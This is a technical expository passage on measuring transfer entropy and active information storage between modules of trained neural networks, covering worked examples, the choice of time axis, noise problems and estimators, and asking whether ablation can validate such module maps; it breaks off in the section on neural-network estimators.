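# Transfer entropy and active information storage between modules of trained neural networks, and whether ablation can validate them

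## What transfer entropy, active information storage and ablation are

Transfer entropy and active information storage are measures from information theory for systems whose parts change over time and affect one another. Transfer entropy (TE) is the information that one part's past gives about another part's next state, beyond what the second part's own past gives. Active information storage (AIS) is the information that a part's past gives about its own next state. Researchers have applied TE in neuroscience, finance, climate science and engineering (*Simple physical systems as a reference for multivariate information dynamics*, 2025). Many systems in those fields are hard to take apart or interfere with.

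A trained neural network is easier to examine because its developers know the wiring exactly, can record every internal value, and can overwrite any of those values in the middle of a computation. But the wiring alone doesn't clearly show which parts pass information to which while the network runs. One way to describe this is to group the network's units into modules, record their activity, and compute TE for every ordered pair of modules and AIS for each module. The resulting table is a module map. A more direct approach is ablation, which means replacing a module's output with some other value and measuring what changes.

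A module here is any group of units that the analyst treats as one part of the network, such as a recurrent sub-network, an attention head (one of the many small parts of a language model that move information between positions in the text) or an expert (one of several sub-networks among which a model routes its input). *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro, 2026) uses the broader word "component" for anything inside a network that takes in a signal, processes it and outputs an activation, from a single neuron up to a layer.

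Recording a module at successive time steps gives a time series. The measures below require probabilities, but a recording is only one sequence of values. *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence* (Wibral, Lizier and Priesemann, 2014) therefore treats the recording as one outcome of a random process, with a separate random variable for each time step. The analyst can then estimate the probabilities from many repeated runs or by pooling all the time steps of one run. Pooling is valid only if the process is stationary, meaning that its statistics don't change over time.

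### Entropy and mutual information

The entropy of a variable $Y$ is the average uncertainty about its value, in bits:

$$H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y)$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads three times in four has 0.81 bits, and a coin with two heads has none. The conditional entropy $H(Y \mid Z)$ is the uncertainty about $Y$ that remains, on average, for someone who knows $Z$. Mutual information is the difference between the two, so it measures how much knowing $Z$ reduces the uncertainty about $Y$:

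$$I(Y;Z) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid Z)$$

Conditional mutual information does the same for an observer who already knows some third variable:

$$I(Y;X \mid Z) = H(Y \mid Z) - H(Y \mid X,Z)$$

TE and AIS are both special cases of these formulas, with pasts and next states plugged in.

### The two measures and how they add up

Mutual information by itself is a poor measure of transfer. It is symmetric, so it gives no direction, and two series can share information without either one passing any to the other. Comparing the earlier values of $X$ with the later values of $Y$ isn't enough to fix this, as Schreiber (2000) showed in *Measuring Information Transfer*. He simulated a chain of units with one-way coupling, each following a simple chaotic equation. At one coupling strength, the chain settled into a pattern that alternated between two states. Each unit's next state then followed from its own last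 one, so the units were neither producing nor exchanging information, yet the time-delayed mutual information between neighbours was a full bit.

Schreiber's remedy was to condition on the target's past. For a source $X$ and a target $Y$,

$$TE_{X\to Y} = I\big(Y_{t+1};\, X_t^{(l)} \mid Y_t^{(k)}\big)$$

where $Y_t^{(k)}$ stands for the last $k$ values of the target and $X_t^{(l)}$ for the last $l$ values of the source. The numbers $k$ and $l$ are the history lengths. In the alternating chain this quantity is zero, as it should be. In the direction against the coupling, it stayed consistent with zero at every coupling strength that Schreiber tried.

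AIS came later, as part of a programme to split computation into storage, transfer and modification. Lizier, Prokopenko and Zomaya (2008), in *A framework for the local information dynamics of distributed computation*, define it as the mutual information between a variable's past and its next value:

$$AIS_Y = I\big(Y_{t+1};\, Y_t^{(k)}\big)$$

Strictly, $k$ should go to infinity in both formulas, but in practice it is finite. If $k$ is too short, some information from the target's own history can reach the target's next state through the source and be wrongly counted as transfer.

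A module can have high AIS without holding anything in memory. If its input changes slowly and the module merely passes that input along, the module's past will predict its next state well, but only because the input persists. Lizier and colleagues note more generally that a variable can appear to store information just because of how other parts of the system drive it.

The two measures fit together. Start from all the uncertainty about the target's next state, subtract what its own past explains, then subtract what the source adds:

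$$H(Y_{t+1}) = AIS_Y + TE_{X\to Y} + H\big(Y_{t+1} \mid Y_t^{(k)}, X_t^{(l)}\big)$$

The last term is whatever neither past explains. With several sources, one can add them one at a time, conditioning each on those before it. The later terms are then conditional transfer entropies, which also take the past of other modules or inputs as known. In a network that runs without randomness, the remainder for a single pair of modules comes from the other modules, the inputs and the parts of the history that the analyst left out, rather than from noise.

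### A worked example

Let $X$ be a series of fair coin flips, each 0 or 1. At each step, $Y$ copies the current value of $X$ with probability ½ and otherwise keeps its own value. One step of history is enough for both series, so $k = l = 1$.

Over a long run $Y$ is 0 half the time and 1 half the time, so $H(Y_{t+1}) = 1$ bit.

Suppose an observer knows $Y_t$ but not $X_t$. $Y$ keeps its value with probability ½ and otherwise copies the coin, which matches the old value half the time. The chance that $Y$ stays the same is therefore ½ + ¼ = ¾, and the remaining uncertainty is that of the lopsided coin above, 0.81 bits. So AIS = 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 bits.

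Next, the observer also sees $X_t$. Half the time $X_t$ equals $Y_t$, so copying and keeping give the same result and no uncertainty is left. The other half of the time they differ, and the next value is equally likely to be either one, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. The average is 0.50 bits, so TE = 0.81 − 0.50 = 0.31 bits. The remaining 0.50 bits are noise from the random choice between copying and keeping, which nothing in either series could predict.

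The TE from $Y$ to $X$ and the AIS of $X$ are both zero, because each value of $X$ is a fresh coin flip that does not depend on the past of either module. The module map of this system therefore has two non-zero entries, 0.31 for the TE from $X$ to $Y$ and 0.19 for the AIS of $Y$.

### Values at single time steps

TE and AIS are averages, and one can look at the individual terms. Lizier, Prokopenko and Zomaya (2008), in *Local information transfer as a spatiotemporal filter for complex systems*, rewrote TE as a plain average over observations, which gives every time step a local value:

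$$te_{X\to Y}(t+1) = \log_2 \frac{p\big(y_{t+1} \mid y_t^{(k)}, x_t^{(l)}\big)}{p\big(y_{t+1} \mid y_t^{(k)}\big)}$$

Local AIS has the same form, with $p(y_{t+1} \mid y_t^{(k)})$ on top and $p(y_{t+1})$ below. Averages of either quantity can never fall below zero, but local values can. A local value is negative whenever the extra knowledge made the thing that actually happened look less likely. The copy-or-keep example has only three kinds of step:

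| What happens | How often | Local AIS | Local TE | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X$ equals $Y$, so $Y$ stays the same | ½ | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0 |
| $X$ differs from $Y$, and $Y$ keeps its value | ¼ | 0.58 | −0.58 | 1 |
| $X$ differs from $Y$, and $Y$ copies $X$ | ¼ | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.50 |

In the second row, an observer who saw that $X$ differed from $Y$ would have lowered the probability of $Y$ staying the same from ¾ to ½, but $Y$ stayed the same. In the third row, the observer's error comes from $Y$'s own past, which made a change look unlikely. The probabilities are correct in both cases. They improve an observer's predictions on average, but they still mislead at some steps.

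Local values show when transfer happens, which an average hides. Lizier and colleagues computed them for a cellular automaton, a row of binary cells that all update by one fixed rule. Where a travelling pattern ran into the repeating background, the cell's local AIS was −1.09 bits, because more background was likely given its past. The neighbour on the side the pattern came from supplied 2.02 bits of local TE. In *Information-theoretic analyses of neural data to minimize the effect of researchers' assumptions*, Wollstadt, Rathbun and colleagues (2023) compared the local AIS of the input to a synapse in the cat's visual system with the local TE across that synapse. They concluded that the synapse codes for predictable rather than surprising input.

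### The link to Granger causality

Economists developed a similar idea, Granger causality, decades earlier. $X$ Granger-causes $Y$ if adding the past of $X$ to a linear regression of $Y$ on its own past improves the predictions. The usual measure is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the error variance without $X$ to the error variance with it. Barnett, Barrett and Seth (2009) proved in *Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables* that when all the variables are jointly Gaussian, this measure is twice the transfer entropy in natural-log units.

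The entropy of a Gaussian variable depends only on its variance, through the term ½ ln(variance). TE is a difference of two such entropies, so it equals half the log of the variance ratio. If knowing the source's past halves the variance of the prediction error, TE is half a bit. *Correlation-induced suppression of Granger causality and Gaussian transfer entropy* (2026) relies on the same identity to carry results between Granger causality and TE.

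The equivalence does not hold outside the Gaussian case. Suppose $Y$'s next value is the exclusive-or of the current values of $X$ and $Y$ (1 if they differ, 0 if they agree), with $X$ again a stream of fair coin flips. A linear regression detects no dependence on $X$, while TE is a full bit. TE is harder to estimate from data than the much simpler regression, and the main reason to use it is that trained networks are strongly nonlinear.

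### Redundancy and synergy

The exclusive-or case is also the standard example of synergy, which is information about a target that appears only when several sources are known together. Redundancy is information about the target that several sources each carry. *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (Williams and Beer, 2010) illustrates redundancy with two sources that are both copies of the target, so either one alone provides all the information about it.

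TE conditions on the target's past. As Wollstadt and colleagues explain, this removes the information that the source and that past carry redundantly and adds the information they provide only jointly. In the copy-or-keep example, $X_t$ gives 0.19 bits about $Y_{t+1}$ on its own and 0.31 bits when $Y_t$ is known. The 0.12-bit difference is the synergy between $X$ and the past of $Y$ minus their redundancy. A TE value is therefore not quite the amount of information that moved from the source to the target.

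### Ablation, and the question of checking one with the other

Ablation means replacing a module's output, or one connection, with a fixed, average, resampled or noisy value and measuring what changes. Cirillo and colleagues list three common versions. Zero ablation sets the output to zero, mean ablation sets it to its average over a dataset, and interchange ablation swaps in the output that the same module produced on a different input. In their example of interchange ablation, a network that classifies sounds was processing a recording of rain when they replaced one early module's output with the output it had produced for a vacuum cleaner. The network's score for "vacuum cleaner" rose from 0.002 to 7.753, and its answer changed from rain to vacuum cleaner.

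The effect of an ablation depends on what replaces the original value. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value for a network, not necessarily a neutral one. In the copy-or-keep system, holding $X$ at 0 makes $Y$ drop to 0 the first time it copies $X$ and stay there. $Y$'s entropy falls from 1 bit to 0 and its AIS also falls to 0, a much larger loss than the 0.31 bits of TE. If fresh coin flips replace $X$ instead, $Y$'s entropy and AIS don't change, although $Y$ no longer follows the original $X$. Mean ablation would set $X$ to 0.5, a value it never takes in the original system.

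Lizier and Prokopenko (2008), in *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect*, distinguish two questions: how much does *knowing* the source's state help to predict the target, and how much would *changing* the source's state alter the target? TE answers the first. Although it looks directional, it measures correlation in observed data. In the original paper, Schreiber found more transfer from a sleeping patient's heart rate to the patient's breathing than the other way round, but added that they might both be responding to a common trigger. Similarly, if the toy system had a third series that duplicated $X$ but had no connection to $Y$, its TE to $Y$ would also be 0.31 bits, even though ablating it would have no effect on $Y$.

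Ablation answers the second question, as does interventional information flow, a measure by Ay and Polani that uses values set from outside the system. Barnett and colleagues hold that only perturbing a system can unambiguously identify its physical causal structure. Ablation is therefore the obvious way to test whether large entries in a module map correspond to large effects when the modules are ablated.

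But an ablation can itself go wrong. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, compared two ways of zeroing the attention heads of GPT-2 small, an early language model. The first, a natural way to write the code, actually zeroed a slice of the output after the model had already mixed all the heads together. The second removed each head correctly. Across the model's 144 heads, the two sets of effects were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.057), and their five most important heads did not overlap. So when a module map and a set of ablations disagree, either may be wrong. Both may also be right, because how well one module's activity predicts another's can differ from the effect of ablating it. Can ablation validate a map of transfer entropies at all, and if so, which of its entries?

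## Turning a trained network into time series

To compare a module map with a set of ablations, an analyst must first turn the network into time series. This means deciding which units make up a module, what counts as one time step, and which numbers represent the module at each step. Some choices determine the result before any estimation starts, because they make TE zero for every pair of modules, whatever the network does, or leave it with no finite value.

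### Which units make up a module

The easiest module boundaries to use are those of the architecture. An ablation can then replace the output of exactly the module that the map describes. But architectural boundaries need not match any division of function, as Béna and Goodman (2025) showed with very small networks in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*.

Each network had two recurrent modules of 25 neurons, densely connected inside and sparsely connected to each other. Each module received a picture of one handwritten digit. The network had to name one of the two digits, and which one depended on whether the two were both odd, both even, or one of each. A module could therefore recognise its own digit and send the other module a single bit, odd or even. To score how modular the wiring was, Béna and Goodman used a standard measure from network science,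 Q, which here has a simple form:

$$Q = \frac{1-p}{2(1+p)}$$

where $p$ is the fraction of the possible connections between the modules that actually exist. Q is 0 when all of them exist and approaches its maximum of 0.5 as they disappear.

They measured specialisation by training a separate classifier to read the digits from each module, by ablating a module, and by correlating a module's states across inputs that shared a digit. All three measures showed a similar trend. Specialisation was weak even above Q = 0.4, which would usually count as very modular, and it rose sharply only close to the maximum, where the modules were almost completely separate. The abstract of an earlier version of the paper says that modular wiring does not guarantee specialisation "except at extreme levels". At Q = 0.4, about 70 of the 625 possible connections between the modules exist in each direction, and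 at Q = 0.49 about six do.

*Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization* describes something similar in a working-memory task with two independent items. Recurrent networks with two predefined groups of units mixed the two memories within each group unless training also reduced the mutual information between the groups.

If both modules carry information about both digits, TE between them can be low even when they share many connections, because the target's past already contains much of what the source's past could add. Ablating one module may reduce accuracy only slightly, because the other has the same information. Béna and Goodman used toy networks, which specialised more when they had fewer neurons or a narrow bottleneck before the output. A larger model might divide its work more cleanly, but an analyst would have to measure that rather than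 infer it from the wiring.

Specialisation also changed from one time step to the next. With constant images and many connections, it dropped as soon as the modules began to communicate. When the images appeared at random moments, specialisation followed their timing. A single map averaged over all steps would mix these phases.

### What counts as a step of time

A recurrent network already has a time axis, because it computes its state at each step from its state at the step before. *Estimating the Unique Information of Continuous Variables* (2021) uses this time axis for two sub-networks of a simulated chaotic network. It splits the information that their pasts give about one sub-network's next state into parts. The TE from the other sub-network (the source), estimated separately with a standard software package, matched the sum of the information that only the source's past gives and the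 synergy between the two pasts. The paper also applies the decomposition to small trained networks with five recurrent neurons and one output neuron.

In a language model, the order of tokens (words or parts of words) can also serve as the time axis. The model produces text one token at a time, and each attention head runs once per token, so any quantity recorded from a head, such as the norm of its output, forms a series as long as the text. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) builds two such series of activations for every pair of heads to find out which heads combine information and which preserve it.

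When tokens are the time steps, a head in layer 3 can affect a head in layer 7 within the same step. TE as defined above misses this effect because it uses the source's past to predict the target's next state. It picks up only influence that reaches later tokens, or correlations that persist from one token to the next. A later layer can affect an earlier one only through the token that the model outputs and then reads back in. An ablation that lasts for the whole text affects all of these routes, so a head with a small TE and a large ablation effect may act within a single token.

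Treating layer depth as time would bring the within-token route back in. One pass through the model would be the series, and each layer a time step. *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces* (2026) traces this idea to work that treated deep networks as differential equations solved in small steps. In a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, the state that evolves is the residual stream, a vector that every layer reads from and adds to. *Transformer Dynamics* (2025) measures the mutual information between each unit of this stream at one layer and the same unit at the next. This works because every unit of the stream exists at every layer and so has a past, whereas a head exists at only one layer and so has none.

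### Testing transfer entropy over layers

Mechanistic Validity's *C03 — Transfer Entropy* nonetheless applies the depth reading to heads and similar components. Mechanistic Validity is an online catalogue of methods for checking claims about circuits, the sets of components that together carry out one task inside a model. For a component $X$ at layer $\ell$ and a later component $Y$ at layer $\ell+k$, its definition is

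$$TE_{X\to Y} = I\big(Y_{\ell+k};\, X_\ell \mid Y_{\ell+k-1}\big)$$

The difficulty is $Y_{\ell+k-1}$, the target's own earlier state. A head in layer 8 has no such state, so something else must be used in its place. Using the full residual stream just before layer 8, at every position in the text, makes the TE from every source in the model zero. That stream is the head's entire input, so it determines the head's output exactly and leaves no uncertainty for a source to reduce.

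Another candidate is the head with the same number in layer 7, but heads are numbered arbitrarily, so this head is no more the target's past than any other head in that layer. One could also condition on a partial summary of the stream. That can give a positive TE, but its value depends on what the summary leaves out. The value may also be small, because a linear map aligns adjacent layers almost perfectly, according to a finding by Razzhigaev and colleagues cited in *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces*.

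Within one forward pass, layer 8 cannot affect layer 3, so the architecture already fixes the direction of flow. An asymmetry in TE is therefore no evidence for that direction, although the catalogue treats a high TE from $X$ to $Y$ with a low TE from $Y$ to $X$ as "genuine directed flow". To compute a backward value, the analyst would have to use a later layer as the "past" of an earlier one, and ordinary correlation between the layers could make that value large too.

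It is also unclear what the instrument computes. The C03 page describes its script as perturbing one component and measuring how the change spreads. That is an intervention, so agreement with ablation would only show that two interventions agree. Mechanistic Validity's *A07 — Granger Causality / Transfer Entropy* describes the same script as estimating mutual information conditioned on all the other components that could influence the target, and keeping the connections that recur when it resamples the data. If those other components include everything the source reads, they already determine the source's output, and the result is again zero. In Mechanistic Validity's *C08 — Observational Causal Sensitivity Estimation*, the script multiplies the source's variance by the squared gradient of the target with respect to the source, or uses the fit of a regression. Neither calculation is a TE,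 because neither conditions on the target's past.

The project does not present these scores as proof of causation. The A07 page requires a check by intervention, and Mechanistic Validity's *C07 — Granger Causality* warns that a common input from the residual stream can produce a false link. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, a forum post on circuit analysis, points out a further problem with depth: every neuron is a deterministic function of the layer below, which breaks the usual rules for reading a causal graph from statistical independence.

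### Transfer entropy over the course of training

Some studies use training as the time axis. In *Learning in Feedforward Neural Networks Accelerated by Transfer Entropy*, Moldovan, Cataron and Andonie (2021) recorded the outputs of pairs of neurons in adjacent layers as successive training examples passed through the network. They thresholded each output to 0 or 1, computed TE between the two series, and used it to scale the network's weight updates.

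They also shuffled the examples. In a network with fixed weights, a neuron's response to one random example gives essentially no information about any neuron's response to the next, so TE across successive examples should be close to zero. Any real transfer therefore has to come from changes in the weights.

Moldovan, Caţaron and Andonie later found that TE fell both within each epoch (one pass through the training data) and from epoch to epoch (*Information Plane Analysis Visualization in Deep Learning via Transfer Entropy*, 2024). They interpret the fall as a sign that the network is compressing its input. They may be right, but TE estimates from short series tend to be too high, and this error shrinks as the series gets longer. Estimated TE could therefore fall within an epoch even if the network didn't change.

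Pomarico, Cilli and colleagues (2025), in *Transfer entropy and O-information to detect grokking in tensor network multi-class classification*, studied grokking, a sudden improvement on new data after a model has already memorised its training data. Their classifier, built with methods from quantum physics, had a separate set of parameters, or mask, for each class of image, and each time step was one sweep of training. The clearest transfer ran from the "sneaker" mask to the "dress" mask. Pomarico and colleagues call it statistically significant because it exceeded the value for a second dataset by more than one standard deviation. Its z-score was about 1.5, below the usual threshold of about 2, though it reached 2.78 when they kept only the sites that encoded the most relevant features.

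These values measure how parts of a network change together during training, so ablating modules of the trained network cannot confirm or refute them, however strong they are statistically.

### Reducing a module to a few numbers

A module with many units produces a vector at every step. An analyst can keep the whole vector, or reduce it to its mean, its norm (its length) or a few principal components, the directions in which it varies most.

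Each reduction can lose information that matters. If two units always take opposite values, their mean stays at zero however much they change. The norm doesn't distinguish between vectors of the same length that point in different directions. Principal components keep the largest variations, but another module may respond to a small one. Using the whole vector avoids these losses but requires far more data. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) note in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* that the number of samples any good estimator needs to estimate the entropy of a noisy layer grows exponentially with the number of units.

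For a fixed target, summarising the source cannot raise the true TE, because a summary cannot contain more information about the target than the original. Summarising the target can raise or lower it, because this changes both the state to predict and the past that TE conditions on. If the summary drops part of the target's history, the source may supply that part, which is then counted as transfer. Two maps of the same network can therefore rank connections differently just because one uses means and the other uses principal components.

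Zheng (2022), in *Using Transfer Entropy to Understand Information Flow and Connectivity in Neural Networks*, compared several summaries in simulations where the wiring was known. The balanced networks are the most relevant here. Strong excitation and inhibition nearly cancel in these networks, and each neuron fires almost as if at random. TE between pairs of neurons was about the same whether or not they were connected. Zheng attributes this to each neuron supplying only a tiny part of another's input.

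Groups of neurons gave better results, but only with one estimator. In a two-layer network where connections between layers ran only from the first to the second, Zheng computed TE between samples of neurons from each layer, treating each sample as one multivariate series. An estimator that assumes Gaussian variables gave higher values from the first layer to the second than in reverse. A more flexible nearest-neighbour estimator was too noisy to show any structure.

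In another network, Zheng divided the excitatory neurons into two clusters, with dense connections inside each and sparse ones between them. Pairwise TE reflected the overall density of connections but not individual connections. When Zheng averaged the activity of groups of neurons, more information appeared to pass between the excitatory clusters than within them, the opposite of what one would expect from the wiring. The thesis's abstract states that multivariate TE accurately captures the direction of projections in networks with clusters or layers, but the results clearly support this only for layers.

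Smaller simulations without spikes gave better agreement. With two to four units, the nearest-neighbour estimator largely recovered the connections. With ten units, it found false connections and missed real ones, although TE still tended to be higher where a connection existed. A unit whose activity stayed near zero transferred little even when it had strong outgoing connections. Trained networks may also contain modules that are active only on rare inputs. If the recordings miss those inputs, these modules would have low TE no matter how much the network depends on them when they are active.

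### Where the uncertainty comes from

TE measures a reduction in uncertainty, but a trained network usually computes its next state without any randomness. A simple example shows why this is a problem. Let $X$ be a series of independent Gaussian values with variance 1, and let

$$Y_{t+1} = 0.5\,X_t + \text{noise}$$

where the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$. $Y$'s own past says nothing about its next value, which has variance $0.25 + \sigma^2$. Once $X_t$ is known, only the noise variance $\sigma^2$ is left. TE is half the log of the ratio:

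$$TE_{X\to Y} = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\left(1 + \frac{0.25}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

With $\sigma = 0.1$ this is 2.35 bits, and with $\sigma = 0.01$ it is 5.64 bits. Each further tenfold cut in the noise adds about 3.3 bits, with no upper limit, even though the connection from $X$ to $Y$ stays the same.

Bian and Bollt (2025), in *The problem of infinite information flow*, proved a general version of this for systems where the current states of source and target together determine the target's next state. TE is zero if the target's current state alone determines its next state, and infinite if it leaves a continuous range of possible next values. One of their examples compares the rules $u + v$ and $100(u+v)$, keeping only the part of each result after the decimal point. Knowing $u$ and $v$ to two decimal places narrows down the first result considerably and gives no information about the second,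 yet TE is infinite for both.

The finite numbers obtained in practice therefore come from limited data, limited precision or noise. Adding noise on purpose does not necessarily help. For a family of maps that stretch the unit interval by different amounts, Bian and Bollt showed that uniform noise of size $\epsilon$ gives mutual information of $\log(1/\epsilon)$, however much the map stretches. They recommend dividing the values into cells instead. With 300 equal cells, a map that stretches by a factor of 2 has about 7.2 bits of mutual information between input and output, and one that stretches by 10 has about 4.9. These values still depend on the number of cells, but their order now reflects how much each map stretches. Bian and Bollt's general formula for these values is a conjecture, which they supported with simulations.

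Adding the same amount of noise to every module also distorts comparisons between them. TE itself doesn't depend on the units of measurement, but if one module's activations are ten times larger than another's, the noise is ten times smaller relative to the larger activations. In a system like the example above, this can change TE by about 3.3 bits.

Goldfeld and colleagues examined the problem in trained networks, using the mutual information between a network's input and one of its layers. In a deterministic network with a smooth, strictly increasing activation function, this quantity is infinite for continuous inputs. For a finite dataset it equals the entropy of the dataset, because almost any setting of the weights gives each input a distinct activation pattern. With 4,096 equally likely inputs, that is 12 bits at every layer throughout training. Goldfeld and colleagues showed that the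 rises and falls reported in earlier studies depended on how coarsely researchers had binned the activations. The binned values actually tracked how tightly the activations clustered.

The same reasoning applies to a module map. Suppose a deterministic recurrent network receives one of those 4,096 inputs at the start and no later input. If a module's exact state identifies the input, it also determines everything the network will do next. The TE into that module from every other module is therefore zero, and the module's AIS is 12 bits if its next state also identifies the input. Rounding the recordings would produce other values, but those would partly reflect how the recordings were rounded.

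TE can be zero even when one unit influences another very strongly. *Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality* (2020) analyses two coupled units, each with two possible states. As the coupling grows, the source determines the target's next state more reliably, but the two units also come to be in the same state at every step. The target's own past then already contains all the information the source could add, so TE falls to zero where a measure of causal influence should be largest.

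TE is finite and informative only if something is uncertain, and the choice of what is uncertain changes what the TE map means. The uncertainty often comes from the input. When a recurrent network receives new data at every step, each step adds uncertainty, and TE measures how well an observer who doesn't see the data can predict one module's response from another module's past. Some of that may just be forecasting the input. When a language model reads a fixed text, the text is the source of uncertainty.

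When a language model generates text, it usually picks each token at random from a probability distribution. The random choice is made after the last layer and reaches all the modules through the next input, so it acts as a shared disturbance rather than as noise in any one connection. If the model always picks the most likely token, this randomness disappears and the prompt alone determines the rest of the run. Two maps of the same model can therefore differ because of the sampling settings.

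The remaining option is noise inside the network. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) distinguishes noise that is part of a network's operation from noise that researchers add only when they measure it. When the noise is part of the operation, later layers receive the noisy values, so TE measures how much of a signal gets through. Noise added only for measurement just sets the resolution of the recording.

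Goldfeld and colleagues trained image classifiers with the noise built in. Without noise, the classifier made 50 errors on average on a standard set of handwritten digits. With a noise standard deviation of 0.1 it made 51, with 0.2 it made 86, and with 0.5 about 2,200. The smallest amount of noise barely affected accuracy there, but anyone who adds noise to a model trained without it would have to check this again. The ablations should then also run on the noisy network, since that is the network the map describes.

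## Estimating the two quantities from a finite recording

The definitions of TE and AIS use exact probabilities, but an analyst has only a recording of $N$ time steps. Most estimators in effect predict the target's next state twice, once from its own past and once with the source's past added, and estimate TE from the improvement. *Transfer Entropy as a Log-likelihood Ratio* (Barnett and Bossomaier, 2012) shows that if an analyst fits both predictions by maximum likelihood, and the model can represent the true system, the average gain in log-likelihood per step converges to TE as the recording grows. The same approach estimates AIS by comparing a prediction from the module's own past with one that uses no past.

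### Counting in bins

The simplest method, the plug-in estimator, sorts the values of each series into bins, counts how often each combination of source past, target past and next target state occurs, and uses the observed frequencies as the probabilities in the definition. It assumes nothing about the shape of the relationship and suits recordings that are already discrete, such as which expert a model chooses for each token. With continuous activations, binning discards detail, and Barnett and Bossomaier warn that the estimates may not approach the correct value steadily.

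The plug-in estimator also finds transfer where none exists. Even if the source is irrelevant, the counts in a finite recording come out slightly uneven by chance, and the estimator treats this unevenness as information. If the source's past has $a$ possible states, the target has $b$ and the target's past has $c$, the average excess is about

$$\text{bias} \approx \frac{(a-1)(b-1)\,c}{2N\ln 2}\ \text{bits}$$

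This follows from a result of Barnett and Bossomaier. When the true TE is zero and $N$ is large, $2N$ times the estimate in nats (1 nat is 1.44 bits) has a chi-squared distribution, whose mean is the number of parameters added by including the source in the model. A model without the source needs $b-1$ probabilities for each of the $c$ target pasts. A model with the source needs $b-1$ for each of the $ac$ combinations of source and target pasts, so the difference is $(a-1)(b-1)c$. A positive true TE shifts the distribution, but the estimate still exceeds the true value by the same amount on average.

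With 100 steps, two bins and $k = l = 1$, the bias is 0.014 bits, which is small next to the 0.31 bits of the copy-or-keep example. With eight bins and $k = 2$, the formula gives 22.6 bits, although TE cannot exceed 3 bits, the entropy of eight equally likely states. The formula no longer holds because 100 steps are far too few to cover the 512 combinations of source past and target past. Reducing the bias to 0.1 bits would take about 22,600 steps, or about 204,000 if $l$ is also 2. AIS has a similar bias, $(b-1)(c-1)/(2N\ln 2)$, which gives 3.2 bits with the same settings, also above the 3-bit limit.

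Each extra step of history multiplies the number of possible pasts. *Identifying Effective Connectivity between Stochastic Neurons with Variable-Length Memory* (Izzi, Ferreira and colleagues, 2024) applies the plug-in estimator to the spikes of simulated neurons, recorded as zeros and ones. Even with two states, the paper's convergence argument allows the history length to grow only about as fast as the logarithm of the recording length.

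### Comparing two regressions

The linear-Gaussian estimator needs far less data. It uses the two Granger-causality regressions described earlier, with and without the source's past:

$$TE_{X\to Y} = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{own past}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{both pasts}}}$$

For AIS, the numerator is the target's total variance and the denominator is $\sigma^2_{\text{own past}}$. If the target is a vector, the determinant of the error covariance matrix replaces each variance.

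Lizier (2014), in *JIDT*, gives the number of extra parameters for this case as $l$ times the number of source dimensions times the number of target dimensions. For two modules of ten numbers each, with $l = 1$ and 1,000 steps, the bias is therefore about 0.07 bits. A plug-in estimate for the same pair, with only two bins per number and $k = 1$, would have more than a billion extra parameters.

The estimator assumes linearity, so it misses relationships like the exclusive-or. It is still a sensible first choice for large modules and short recordings, and it did better than nearest-neighbour estimation in Zheng's two-layer network.

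### Counting nearest neighbours

Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger, in *Estimating Mutual Information*, introduced a method that needs neither bins nor linearity. Others later extended it to conditional mutual information and so to TE. Each time step becomes a point whose coordinates are the target's next state, the target's past and the source's past. The calculation, as Lizier sets it out, then runs as follows:

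1. For each point, find the distance to its $K$-th nearest neighbour, taking the largest of the differences between coordinates as the distance.
2. Count the points within that distance when only the target's past matters ($n_{p}$), when the past and the next state matter ($n_{py}$), and when the past and the source matter ($n_{px}$).
3. Average over all points:

$$TE_{X\to Y} = \psi(K) + \big\langle \psi(n_{p}+1) - \psi(n_{py}+1) - \psi(n_{px}+1)\big\rangle\ \text{nats}$$

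Here $\psi$ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large counts. Among the steps with a similar target past and a similar source past, a fraction of about $K/n_{px}$ also had a similar next state. Among all steps with a similar target past, regardless of the source's past, the fraction was about $n_{py}/n_{p}$. The formula is approximately the average log of the first fraction divided by the second, so it is positive when knowing the source's past makes the next state easier to predict.

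The neighbourhood shrinks where data are plentiful and grows where they are scarce. Kraskov and colleagues found in simulations that their mutual information estimate averages zero for independent variables, in any number of dimensions. The estimate also changes little with $K$ once $K$ is about 4 or more. The method therefore suits nonlinear relationships between modules that the analyst has reduced to a few numbers each. The analyst should first put all the coordinates on a common scale, because one distance applies to all of them. The method also assumes that values have a smooth density, and this assumption fails for units that often output exactly zero.

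High dimensions are the main difficulty, because points become so spread out that even nearest neighbours are no longer similar. The number of samples needed grows exponentially with dimension, and *Embedded Polygon Symbolic Transfer Entropy (EPSTE)* (2026) gives this as a reason to convert a series into a simpler set of symbols before estimating TE. But Lizier warns that symbolic methods that keep only the rank order of values can mislead when the sizes of the values also matter.

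Lizier's JIDT, a free toolkit that also runs from Python and MATLAB, includes all three of these estimators for both TE and AIS. In its first release, the continuous AIS estimators accepted only one number per time step, although the TE estimators accepted vectors. IDTxl, a Python package that can call JIDT's estimators, automatically chooses which past steps to include and greedily selects the modules to condition on.

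### Training neural networks to estimate transfer entropy

Neural networks can in principle learn nonlinear relationships between large modules. The most direct approach is to train one network to predict the target from its own past, train another that also sees the source's past, and subtract the second loss from the first. If the loss is the average negative log-probability on new data, it can never fall below the true conditional entropy. This is Gibbs' inequality, which Barnett and Bossomaier use in their proof. Each loss is therefore an entropy plus some error, $e_1$ or $e_2$, that is zero or more:

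$$L_{\text{own past}} - L_{\text{both pasts}} = TE_{X\to Y} + e_1 - e_2$$

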